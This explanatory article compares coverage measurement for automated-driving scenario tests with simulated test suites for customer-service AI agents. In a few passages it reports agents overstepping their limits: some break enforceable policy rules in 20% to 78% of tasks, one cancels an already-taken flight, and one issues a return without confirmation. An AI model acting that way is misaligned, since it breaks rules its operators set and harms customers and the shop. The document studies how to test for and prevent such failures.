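# Measuring how much of the real world a simulated agent test suite covers

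## What coverage means for driving tests and for agent tests

Coverage is how well a set of tests represents the situations a system will meet in use. It matters most when developers test mainly in simulation, because a simulation contains only the situations someone put into it. Automated-driving engineers have worked on measuring coverage for years. Developers of customer-service AI agents started more recently, and some have borrowed their methods from driving.

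### The two kinds of system

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without a human driver, within stated conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling in that task, but excludes choosing the destination. The stated conditions, such as area, weather and time of day, form the system's operational design domain.

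A language agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by conversing and calling software tools. A tool call is a request the agent makes to other software, for example to look up an order. The model writes the name of the tool and the details the tool needs, the software carries out the request, and the model reads the result before its next step.

Two invented systems serve as examples throughout. The first, the "refund agent", is an online shop's support agent. It can look up orders, refund a customer up to a limit (say €100), change a delivery address and hand the conversation over to a person. The second is a robotaxi that carries passengers within one city district. The European Commission's regulation already covers this kind of passenger transport "on a predefined area".

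### What a simulated test suite consists of

A test suite is a set of tests that developers run together. In simulation, each test needs a world, other actors, a task and a rule for what counts as passing.

| | District robotaxi | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| World | Streets, signals, weather and a model of how the car moves | A database of customers and orders, the four tools, the shop's policy |
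| Other actors | Simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians | A simulated user, meaning a language model that plays the customer |
| Task | Take a passenger from one address to another | Resolve the customer's request |
| Pass rule | The car arrives without a collision or a traffic offence | The database ends up correct and the agent has followed the policy |

Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) describes software that generates whole journeys, such as a 20-minute robotaxi trip across San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, built the software from more than 20 million miles of its own driving, plus outside data on crashes and ordinary driving.

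The closest published example to the refund agent is the mock shop in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database, and a policy document to follow. Each of the 115 retail tasks begins with an instruction that only the simulated user sees. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only either the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has to find out what she wants by asking. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single correct end state, in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The program also checks that the agent's messages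 contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

A pass rule of this kind is quick and objective, but it can pass an agent that handled the conversation badly. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass even if it issued the return without asking the customer to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy. The rule can also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of a university leaderboard for agents, counts 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as having known faults, including incorrect answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since released corrections. Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks in the current version, across airline, retail, telecom and banking.

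Driving engineers define a situation separately from the rule for passing the test. A scenario describes one situation and how it develops over time, with concrete values, such as a van 12 metres ahead moving into the robotaxi's lane at 40 km/h. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) calls a scenario a test case once it has criteria for judging the result. A scenario category is the qualitative class a scenario belongs to, here "another car cuts in".

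### Why a pass rate gives so little information

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018) observes that a tester can generate endless scenarios from one category, because speed and distance are continuous and the step between values can always be made smaller. A driving system could therefore pass 500 variations of a car cutting in without being tested on a child running out between parked vans. Similarly, the refund agent could pass 500 tests in which customers ask where their parcel is, each with a different name, mood and order number, without being tested on a customer who wants to redirect a parcel that the courier has already collected.

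*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) adopts an argument from earlier work by Alexander and colleagues that a coverage measure should give a percentage, and that testers should be able to reach 100% in practice. Kilometres driven and scenarios simulated don't meet this standard because both can grow without limit. The number of failures found doesn't meet it either, because nobody knows how many there are to find.

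A pass rate is also a weighted average, and whoever writes the tests sets the weights, often without meaning to. Suppose the refund agent passes 495 of 500 parcel questions and 12 of 20 refund requests, for a pass rate of 97.5% (507 of 520). Suppose also that a quarter of the shop's real conversations are refund requests and the rest are parcel questions. With the same success rate in each group, the agent would handle about 89% of real conversations correctly (0.75 × 99% + 0.25 × 60%). If some customers also ask to change their delivery address, neither figure accounts for those requests, because the suite doesn't test them.

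Published benchmarks show signs of the same lopsidedness. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) examined 52 agent benchmarks and found that three well-chosen tasks from each benchmark nearly reproduced its full ranking of systems, with a mean correlation of about 0.92. Many of the remaining tasks seem to measure the same abilities. This is only weak evidence of lopsidedness, because a task that adds nothing to a ranking could still be the only one that exposes a particular fault.

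*Skill Coverage* (2026) provides more direct evidence from tests of "skills", which are reusable sets of instructions for agents. It ran 87 tasks three times with each combination of agent and model, and measured the share of behaviours specified in the skills that the runs exercised. Average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51%, so more than half of the behaviours went untested on average. Success rates did not track coverage. The combination with the lowest success rate, 32.95%, exercised 43.73% of the behaviours, close to the top of the range.

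Running each test many times measures how consistently a language agent handles the same request. In the τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but the chance that it would solve a task in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%. Repeats are worth running just to measure this inconsistency, but they add no new kinds of situations to the suite.

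### Three questions under one word

The calculation for the refund agent needed a list of situation types, plus a share and a success rate for each type. People call all three "coverage", though each involves a different question and requires different evidence.

The kinds of situation in the robotaxi's district include cut-ins, cyclists, roadworks and the occasional ambulance. Those in the shop include late parcels, damaged goods, customers with two requests at once and customers who are not who they claim to be. No such list is ever complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes listing every conceivable driving situation as impossible, and calls instead for tests that cover the essential scenarios in the system's original design. For agents, *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) counts tasks as different when they require structurally different sequences of tool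 calls. This rule is workable but ignores everything about the customer.

Grading also affects what goes on the list. Yao and colleagues rewrote each instruction until it allowed only one final database state, because a program could not grade the result otherwise. That choice was reasonable, but it excludes customers who haven't decided between a refund and a replacement, and such customers are common in real shops.

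EU law separates nominal traffic scenarios, which are reasonably foreseeable and not critical, from critical ones, which include edge cases of exceptionally low probability. A tester wants both, in proportions that depend on the purpose of the test. A suite made up mostly of edge cases is good at finding faults, but it can't be used to predict how many customers will have problems unless the tester knows how rare each case is and reweights the results. Those frequencies can only come from records of real use, which most agent benchmarks lack. τ-bench, for example, averages results across its hand-written tasks without weighting them by frequency. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

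The simulated version of a situation may not behave like the real one. A suite might include the right proportion of angry customers, but the customers, played by a model, may calm down after one apology. Engineers call such differences the sim-to-real gap. One way to look for it is to have people play the customers while the agent and the pass rule stay the same, as *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) does with τ-bench.

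A test suite can do well on one of these questions and poorly on another. For example, a shop that builds its suite from last month's most common requests will have realistic proportions but may still miss the fraud that happens twice a year. The next sections take the questions in turn, starting with the list of situations.

### The analogy with driving, and the doubt about it

Both systems act step by step among people who react to them. If the robotaxi brakes, the driver behind brakes too. If the refund agent asks for an email address instead of an order number, the customer's next message is different. Once the system departs from what happened in a recorded drive or chat, the recording no longer shows how people would react, so the test needs simulated drivers or customers who respond to what the system does.

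It is also impractical to test robotaxis or agents only in the real world. A robotaxi's mistakes can kill people, and it has to drive a great deal to encounter rare dangers. In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for automated driving systems, which accept simulation as evidence alongside track tests and road trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). An agent's errors usually lose money and goodwill, and testing by hand is slow. ZenML's *Agent Testing and Evaluation Using Autonomous Vehicle Simulation Principles*, a summary of a conference talk, reports that one trial call to a voice agent takes 30 seconds to ten minutes.

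The speaker, Brooke Hopkins, returned to the subject in a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, *Building Reliable Voice Agents Through Simulation*. In her account, driving companies first sent cars through the streets and noted what went wrong. They then scripted individual tests with exact expectations, which were expensive to maintain and soon went out of date. Finally, they ran very large numbers of simulations and counted how often a type of event, such as a hard brake, occurred. Hopkins wants voice agent developers to make the same shift.

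She has worked on driving simulation and has a commercial interest in the comparison. At Waymo she led the evaluation job infrastructure team, which built the tools for launching and running simulations, as she recounts in Coval's *About Us*. She then founded Coval, which sells simulated testing for voice and chat agents. When Coval (2024) announced $3.3 million of funding, it described a self-driving car as "essentially an agent on wheels". A $28 million round, reported in The Next Web's *Coval raises $28M to stress-test AI voice agents*, has since brought its total to $31 million, and more than 60 organisations use its product. The 2025 talk ends with a pitch for that product. None of this makes the argument wrong, but the talk's failure counts are only illustrations, and it contains no data on how well simulated results predicted results with real callers.

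ZenML raises the objection in its assessment that cars are constrained by physics and road rules, while language agents work in a more open space. A van cannot appear from nowhere, and the law limits what its driver may do, but a customer of the refund agent can switch language halfway through, paste in a solicitor's letter, or explain that the parcel was a gift for someone who has since died.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) state the objection more exactly in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*. Testers need to divide or bound the possibilities well enough for a sample to represent the whole, though they have never needed a list of everything a system might do. Agents make this harder because their behaviour is a path of many steps, each of which affects the next, and because an agent fetches part of its own input while it runs. In one of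 the paper's examples, a planning system proposes two reassignments of military units that a tester would naturally put in the same category, but one moves a maintenance unit while the other strips the main attack of its protection an hour before it starts. The same problem arises in the shop, where two €80 refunds look identical as tool calls but one goes to a thief who has taken over a customer's account.

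This argument is serious but so far theoretical. Richard and colleagues infer the difficulty from the properties of agents and test methods, and report no experiments of their own. They think testers can still support narrower claims if they tightly limit the agent's mission and the methods mature.

Driving and conversation differ less than they may seem to. Nobody can list every possible situation in either, and whatever customers type, the refund agent has only four tools and a limit on what it can pay out. These limits don't prevent all harm, because the agent can still promise a refund the shop does not owe or give wrong advice about a return deadline. But they make a narrow agent like this one much better suited to methods from driving tests than a general assistant with a web browser and access to a company's files.

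## Defining the conditions a system is built for

A list of test situations needs a limit, which for driving systems is the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission defines the ODD as the operating conditions in which a system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions can include area, weather, time of day, and kinds of traffic or road that must be present or absent. The robotaxi's ODD might cover streets in its district with a speed limit of 50 km/h or less, between 6 am and midnight, without snow or thick fog.

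An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions a system is built for, but not the events that happen in them. A narrow street with parked vans and pedestrians belongs in a robotaxi's ODD, while a child running out between two vans is a scenario within it. Testers therefore start with the ODD and derive scenarios from it.

### The three groups of conditions

ISO (2023), the International Organization for Standardization, published a common structure for ODDs as its standard 34503. It sorts conditions into three groups.

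| Group | Examples from the standard | Possible entry for the robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, lanes, road surface, junctions, temporary structures | Paved streets in the district, no tram tracks |
| Environmental conditions | Temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates, light, connectivity | Rain up to a stated rate, no snow, mobile signal present |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users and the vehicle itself | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians; own speed up to 50 km/h |

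Traffic lights and movable bridges count as scenery because they stay in one place, even though they change. The standard also calls for objective boundaries, so a developer who wants to allow "light rain" must specify it in millimetres per hour. In coverage work, these attributes become tags, and de Gelder and colleagues count how many scenarios have each tag.

The real conditions where a company runs its vehicles, which ISO calls the target operational domain, may not match the operational design domain (ODD). If it snows four days a year in the district where a robotaxi runs, snow is part of the target operational domain even if the robotaxi's ODD excludes it. A mismatch in the other direction, such as a robotaxi designed for roundabouts in a district that has none, is harmless.

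According to ISO, no practical ODD will include everything that occurs in the target operational domain. A suite could therefore cover every condition in the ODD and still miss some of what the robotaxi encounters on the street. For this reason, the standard calls for tests inside the ODD, at its boundary and outside it, and for a fallback when conditions change during a trip.

### Making the definition machine-readable

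Standards such as ISO 34503 describe ODDs mostly in ordinary language, which test software can't check. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) turns the ISO structure into templates in Pkl, Apple's language for writing configuration files.

Each attribute in a template has a type, and some have a permitted range and a default value. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres and defaults to 2.7. The direction of travel has no default, so the developer has to choose left or right. When Skoglund and colleagues entered a speed limit of 31 in a template that allowed at most 30, Pkl rejected the definition and reported which rule it broke. Pkl can export a valid definition as a data file for other software, and a drawing tool can turn that file into a diagram for reviewers.

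The templates are restrictive, so the ODD contains only the conditions the developer has listed. A permissive ODD contains every condition the developer has not excluded. The choice matters most for conditions that nobody thought of. If the shop recalls a dangerous toaster and the refund agent's ODD doesn't mention recalls, a restrictive definition puts conversations about the recall outside the domain, while a permissive one lets the agent handle them.

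These checks find errors in the document only. They can't show that a vehicle can recognise a 2.7-metre lane. Skoglund and colleagues present the templates as a proof of concept that may contain errors, and they leave checks during operation and links to scenario generators for later work. Tracing a condition back to its safety requirement also needs other tools.

### Adding probabilities

An ODD lists what can occur but not how often. A pass rate depends on those frequencies, just as the refund agent's pass rate depended on its mix of parcel questions and refund requests. Hans-Werner Wiesbrock adds these frequencies to the ODD in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*.

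Wiesbrock's method divides the ODD into classes of situations and gives each class a probability. For the refund agent, one class might be "German, damaged goods, parcel delivered". With many attributes, there are far too many combinations to assign probabilities by hand, so the modeller enters only the overall share of each value, such as 70% German, and a simple rule for each dependence between attributes, such as more late parcels in December. Algorithms then compute a Bayesian network, which models how each condition changes the probability of others. Testers draw their cases at random from this network.

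Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until every case within a class is equally likely to make the system fail. Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that a rough model is still better than none.

Random draws also make it possible to calculate how many tests are enough. Suppose the shop can tolerate a failure rate of p₀ and expects the agent's true rate to be a lower figure, p. Wiesbrock gives the number of tests, n, as:

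n ≥ (a√(p(1 − p)) + b√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

The values a and b depend on how much risk of a wrong verdict the tester accepts. With a 5% risk of rejecting a good agent (a = 1.645) and a 10% risk of accepting a bad one (b = 1.282), a tolerated rate of 1% and an expected rate of 0.5% require about 2,370 tests. This number holds only if the tests are drawn independently and in realistic proportions.

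A system can also perform acceptably on average while serving one group badly. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's detection system misses people with dark skin 200 times as often as people with light skin, yet roughly meets its average target. The remedy is to test each group separately, with the other conditions in the proportions that apply to that group. The shop could test each language separately in the same way.

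Wiesbrock developed the method for image recognition and automatic trains, where public statistics on weather and traffic can provide many of the shares. The shop has only its own conversation records, which don't show how many customers gave up before writing.

### What the vehicle does at the boundary

EU law requires a fully automated vehicle to recognise the conditions of its operational design domain (ODD), respond when one no longer holds, and anticipate when it will leave the ODD. The conditions it must recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and, where relevant, the geographical area.

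At the boundary of the conditions it is built for, the vehicle carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. It signals to its passengers and other road users, for example with its hazard lights, and stops in the safest possible place, normally aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². Stopping from 50 km/h within that limit takes at least 3.5 seconds and 24 metres. The vehicle is then in a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. It may drive on only after its own checks or a human operator has confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone.

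This works because the important conditions are measurable and a stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one. Both assumptions can fail, since a sensor can misjudge fog and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

### Valet parking as the narrow extreme

A regulator can demand more within a smaller ODD. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets rules for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself between a drop-off point and a parking space. The car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer may have to set a lower maximum to suit the parking area. In normal operation, the system can be switched on or off only in a parking space or a designated transition area.

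The regulation lists 17 test scenarios in seven groups:

- handing the car over and getting it back
- overriding the system
- avoiding collisions
- giving way
- refusing to start when the car park's own equipment supplies inadequate information
- coping with covered sensors and objects that are hard to detect
- coping with failures

One scenario has eight obstacle positions, including behind a curve and at the foot of a ramp. Manufacturers select the scenarios that fit their operational design domain (ODD), and the approval authority can add others.

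The narrow domain comes with a stricter safety requirement. A valet parking system has to avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of driving, while vehicles on ordinary roads have to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions. The 2026 regulation also makes unlimited production possible, whereas the earlier scheme for fully automated vehicles limited registrations to 1,500 per vehicle type per year.

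If a brief positioning error makes the car appear to have left the car park, the rules allow it to continue once it has confirmed its position. If the car detects misuse or damage to itself, it must go directly to a minimal risk condition.

### An ODD for the refund agent

The refund agent resembles valet parking more than a robotaxi in that its developer decides exactly which actions it can take. The following ODD is restrictive, so anything it doesn't list is outside the domain.

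| Condition | Inside the domain | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and amounts | Look up orders; refund up to €100 per order in total; change an address before dispatch; hand over to a person | Yes, at every tool call |
| Request types | Late, missing or damaged parcels; returns within 30 days; address changes | Only by interpreting the messages |
| Languages | German and English | Mostly, but mixed or very short messages cause errors |
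| Customer states | Account holder who has passed the identity check; may be annoyed, but not threatening or in distress | Identity check yes, mood only as an estimate |
| Policy version | The returns policy in force when the customer ordered | Yes, by comparing dates |
| State of the records | Order found, courier status less than 24 hours old, no open payment dispute | Yes, except for errors in the records themselves |
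| Length of conversation | At most 20 customer messages in one session | Yes, with a counter |

The ISO groups fit loosely, with the tools, policy and records as the scenery and the customer as a dynamic element. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose an ODD for language agents that covers who has authorised what and social norms such as privacy, as well as the physical conditions familiar from driving. They also propose an "autonomy envelope", which sets how independently the agent may act, which tools it may use and how many steps it may take before a checkpoint. In the shop, an old courier status could shrink the envelope so that the agent could still look up orders but not pay refunds. Bensalem and colleagues report no experiments on the idea, but illustrate it with a care robot.

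The target operational domain is whatever customers bring to the chat. If 4% of them write in Polish, Polish is part of that domain even if the ODD excludes it. Tests should include these customers, but the agent should pass if it hands the conversation over and leaves the database unchanged.

### What carries over and what breaks

The operational design domain (ODD) also applies to agents, with some changes. Permissions and tools can have exact limits, often more exact than those for driving conditions, because software can block a tool call before it takes effect. For example, a program can compare a €101 refund with a €100 limit exactly, whereas a robotaxi has to estimate how hard it is raining and can get it wrong.

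In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) took the written rules for three kinds of agent and checked which ones ordinary program code could enforce. Code could enforce 42 of 51 rules in τ²-Bench (a successor to τ-bench), 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant, and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant, although a language model had written the medical rules. Across all three, code could enforce 74% of the rules, nearly all of them with simple checks.

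When rules appeared only in their instructions, agents broke enforceable ones in 20% to 78% of tasks. Checking the rules in code removed a large class of these violations, and agents completed at least as many tasks as before. One likely reason is that a blocked agent receives an error message and can try something permitted. Hong and colleagues note that τ²-Bench relies on the model to follow some basic rules, so an airline agent can cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken.

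Their survey of 80 safety and security benchmarks also supports limiting the method to narrow agents. Five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a specific job had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, compared with none of the 55 for general-purpose agents.

The rules that code could not enforce were about tone, invented information, the order of steps in a procedure, and judgements about what people mean. One τ²-Bench rule forbids the agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest that a program could block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but a customer who writes "you owe me something for this" would then get nothing.

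The same problem affects the request types in the refund agent's ODD. "It never came, and the neighbour's camera shows why" might be a missing parcel, an accusation against the courier or the start of a police matter. The agent has to interpret the message to decide whether it is inside the domain, and the model that interprets it is the one under test. If the model misreads the message as an ordinary missing parcel, every later tool call can still be valid. A robotaxi can also misjudge fog, but an engineer can measure the fog with a separate instrument. The nearest equivalent for the meaning of a message is a second model or a person, and either may misread it too.

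Developers can also look for the boundary by experiment. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) used a language model to probe software that detects other aircraft from a camera. The language model chose combinations of time of day, cloud, background, season and weather, 1,440 in all, and a statistical model tracked where failures seemed likely. The method found failures faster than random sampling. In a simpler test on coloured digits, it did better when the failures followed a pattern, such as one missing colour, than when they were scattered. For the refund agent, a similar search might show that failures cluster among English messages about two orders. It would not find a condition that nobody had listed, because a person had to supply the categories. Martin and colleagues hope to remove that requirement.

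The agent's own actions can create conditions that the list leaves out. Suppose it refunds €60 for a damaged lamp and, ten messages later, another €60 for the same order. A €100 limit on single payments would allow both, so the table sets a limit per order. Promises are harder to control. If the agent tells a customer that she can keep the lamp and still get her money back, she returns the next day with a written commitment that the policy doesn't provide for and the records don't show. A robotaxi also changes its surroundings, for instance when it stops and a queue forms behind it, but its sensors can usually detect the queue. The shop can at least have the agent record each promise in a field and check that field in the next conversation.

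### Handing over to a person

An agent's equivalent of the minimal risk condition is to stop making changes and pass the conversation to a person. The match is imperfect because a parked car stays stopped without help, while an agent that hands over at 2 am may reach nobody. The agent can also stop at a bad point, such as after cancelling a replacement but before paying the refund. To stop safely, it therefore has to leave the records consistent, give the next person a summary and tell the customer when to expect an answer.

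When an agent should hand over to a person depends partly on cost. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) weighs the cost of a wrong action against the cost of human labour. If a wrong refund costs the shop €80 and a person's time costs €4, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%. The rule works only if the agent can estimate this chance. In the paper's experiments, some models overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it, and the direction also varied by subject. An agent that estimates its chance of being wrong at 2% when it is really 10% would go ahead, and the shop would lose €8 on average to save €4 of labour.

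Fixed rules can make part of the decision to hand a conversation to a person, rather than leaving it all to the model. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which signals from the conversation can suggest a handover, but a program decides whether to make it, using counts of earlier clarifications and requests for a person. This makes the decision predictable, although the program still depends on the model to raise the signal.

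*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that a customer triage agent achieved more than 90% on both precision and recall for handovers, in an evaluation that relied partly on synthetic scenarios. Precision is the share of handovers that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary handovers that the agent made. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations fell outside its ODD, an agent with 90% on both would hand over 45 of them, miss five, and hand over five others that it could have handled. Testers can count missed handovers only among the kinds of cases they knew to include, so the real recall may be lower.

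An agent that hands every case to a person would never miss one that needs human help, but it would save no work. Handing over too late can also cause problems. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that chats the agent handled without escalation were 64.6% shorter than those handled by people. When software called in a person after detecting frustration, the chats were longer and the service was worse. People who stepped in earlier, on their own initiative, could resolve the problem and partly repair the customer's mood. Frustrated customers may have had harder problems, which could explain some of the difference.

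Handovers also tend to arrive together, because one cause can push many cases over the boundary at once. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a power cut that hit nearly a third of San Francisco. The company's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service. It had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and has since begun giving the cars information about outages so that they need to ask less often. A courier strike could cause a similar backlog at the shop, because every customer's courier status would go out of date on the same morning. The €4 for a person's time is based on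 someone being free, so it leaves out the effect of such a backlog.

An agent can avoid some full handovers by asking a colleague a short question. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, gives the example of a customer who has two active orders and mentions cancelling only one. The agent asks a colleague to choose from a fixed set of answers, with a default if nobody replies in time, and then finishes the task itself. For a refund, the default would have to be no action. The protocol also requires agents to record a reason when they decline to act, such as insufficient evidence, conflicting policies or a lack of authority. If most of the shop's handovers have the same recorded reason, the cause may be a missing tool, an unclear policy or an overly tight limit in the ODD.

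## Measuring how many driving scenarios have been covered

Once developers have defined a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), testers need to know how much of it their scenarios cover. To express this as a percentage, they need a finite list to compare the scenarios with, because the number of kilometres driven and the number of concrete scenarios can both grow without limit.

Some coverage measures can never reach 100%. The review *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes one that treats each recorded scenario as a small region in a space of values such as speed and distance. It estimates the size of the whole space from how quickly new recordings stop adding to the covered part, and only infinite data would fill that space. Counting scenario categories and tags avoids both the estimate and the need for infinite data.

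### Categories and tags

De Gelder and colleagues treat a drive as a continuous sequence of scenarios, which may overlap. For example, the van ahead of the robotaxi might brake while a motorcycle overtakes, which counts as two scenarios. Software identifies scenarios using rules, such as classifying a scenario as a "cut-in" if a car changes lane and becomes the vehicle directly ahead. Each record includes the actual speeds and distances, along with tags such as "rain" or "vehicle at left". The "vehicle at left" tag matters because that vehicle prevents the robotaxi from moving left to avoid the car cutting in.

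The standard ISO 34504 (ISO, 2024) sets out how to categorise scenarios with tags. Developers who describe their ODD in the ISO 34503 format can take their tags from this standard, so that the conditions in the ODD have matching tags.

Tag coverage compares the number of scenarios found with the number wanted. If N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L, and testers want at least n of each combination, then:

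tag coverage = [sum over all tags L and categories C of min(n, N(L, C))] / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Suppose the robotaxi's testers use two categories and two tags, want five scenarios of each combination, and find the following:

| | Rain | Darkness |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | 40 | 12 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 5 | 1 |

With each count capped at five, the total is 16 out of a possible 20, or 80%. Without the cap, the 40 cut-ins in rain would make up for the shortage of pedestrians at night.

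### Covering the domain and covering the recordings

Tag coverage measures whether the scenarios cover the ODD, but it can't reveal a missing category because it counts only the categories on the list. To look for missing categories, de Gelder and colleagues propose three measures of whether the scenarios account for everything in the recordings.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Time-based coverage | [Sum over all moments t of min(n, M(t))] / (n × number of moments), where M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t |
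| Actor-based coverage | Relevant road users with a part in at least one scenario / all relevant road users |
| Actor-over-time coverage | For each relevant road user, the share of its relevant time that it spends in a scenario, averaged over all of them |

Testers decide which road users are relevant, such as everyone within 20 metres or every emergency vehicle. If a cyclist rides beside the robotaxi for ten seconds but is part of a scenario for only the last two, actor-based coverage counts the cyclist in full, while actor-over-time coverage counts 20%.

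### The motorway experiment

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measures on highD, drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving at six places on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the one under test, assumed that it could see 100 metres, and found more than 200,000 scenarios in the ten categories they searched for. The most common category, following a vehicle at a steady speed, had 102,308 scenarios, while merging into an occupied lane had 819. Some events may be counted more than once, since one car overtaking another can count once from each car's point of view.

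The 18 tags and ten categories made 180 combinations. The smallest contained 12 scenarios, so tag coverage was 100% at n = 10. At n = 100, the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%. Nine combinations contain fewer than 100 scenarios, and in eight of them the vehicle under test is changing lanes.

The tags can describe any nearby vehicle. Of the 2,992 cut-ins, 2,273 have the tag "truck", but the truck may be in another lane while a car cuts in. Full tag coverage therefore doesn't prove that a truck ever cut in. None of the 18 tags describes weather, light or road layout, which an operational design domain (ODD) would normally include.

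The ten categories covered about 75% of the moments in the recordings. In the remaining 25%, the vehicle under test had no other vehicles around it, or none that fitted a category. Adding the category "no leading vehicle" would raise time-based coverage to 100%.

Actor-based coverage had a different gap. It was 100% for vehicles within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, but lower at 15 metres. In a traffic jam, the second vehicle ahead can be that close, and no scenario category gave it a main role. Coverage fell substantially when de Gelder and colleagues included neighbouring lanes, and was also lower when they included vehicles behind.

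Errors in the software that finds scenarios can distort all of these figures. False detections raise coverage, and missed scenarios lower it.

### Coverage and completeness

A list with only two categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would cover every moment of every recording but be useless for testing. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, reduce this risk by requiring rules that describe what is present. They reject dividing objects into vehicles and non-vehicles unless someone can show that this is enough for the system, because anything unknown would be classed as a non-vehicle without anyone noticing. "No leading vehicle" has the same weakness, because it would cover a moment with a mattress in the lane and no car ahead.

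Glasmacher and colleagues distinguish coverage from completeness. A list of categories is either complete or incomplete, and it is complete if it adequately captures every driving situation relevant to a given use. Coverage is a percentage that expresses how well a set of scenarios represents a defined list or domain, so a high percentage can't prove that the list is complete.

To argue that a list of scenario types is complete, Glasmacher and colleagues break the claim into smaller ones and look for evidence against each. They tested one such claim on the recorded paths of 13,499 road users at four urban junctions. Their software found 59,253 basic scenarios, and every moment of the recordings fell within at least one. This supports the list for those junctions, but they describe the data as far from complete for a reasonable operational design domain (ODD). They also found fewer and fewer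 new scenario types as they added data, which can help testers estimate how many types they have not yet seen. Even a complete list can go out of date, for instance when a new kind of vehicle such as the electric scooter appears.

Other engineers use "completeness" to mean that no information is missing. De Gelder and colleagues call recordings incomplete if the path of a nearby car is missing. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* uses the word for the level of detail in a single scenario, which might lack vehicle speeds or lighting. A claim that a scenario database is "complete" could therefore mean that its list of categories is complete or only that its data fields are filled in.

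### Covering combinations of conditions

Tag coverage checks each tag separately. The robotaxi's tests could include cut-ins in rain and cut-ins in darkness without a single cut-in on a rainy night.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Ten attributes with four possible values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Pairwise testing instead covers every pair of values from two different attributes. There are only 720 such pairs, because there are 45 ways to choose two attributes and 16 pairs of values for each choice. Each test contains 45 of these pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover all 720.

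A smaller example shows how it works. Three attributes with two values each have eight combinations, but these four tests contain every pair of values:

| Test | Road | Light | Other road user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Day | Car |
| 2 | Dry | Night | Cyclist |
| 3 | Wet | Day | Cyclist |
| 4 | Wet | Night | Car |

The pairwise tests never put a cyclist on a wet road at night, so they will miss any robotaxi fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

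The method therefore assumes that most failures need only one or two conditions. The evidence comes from studies by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters caused most of the software failures, and failures that needed three or more were progressively rarer. An example of a two-parameter failure is a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2.

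Engineers disagree about how many attributes to combine. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* says pairs or triples are sufficient for most systems. NIST recommends combinations of four to six for very strong assurance, and reports that in multiple studies these detected every fault that exhaustive testing found. Larger combinations require many more tests. If each attribute has four values, covering every combination of four attributes takes at least 256 tests, and covering every combination of six takes at least 4,096.

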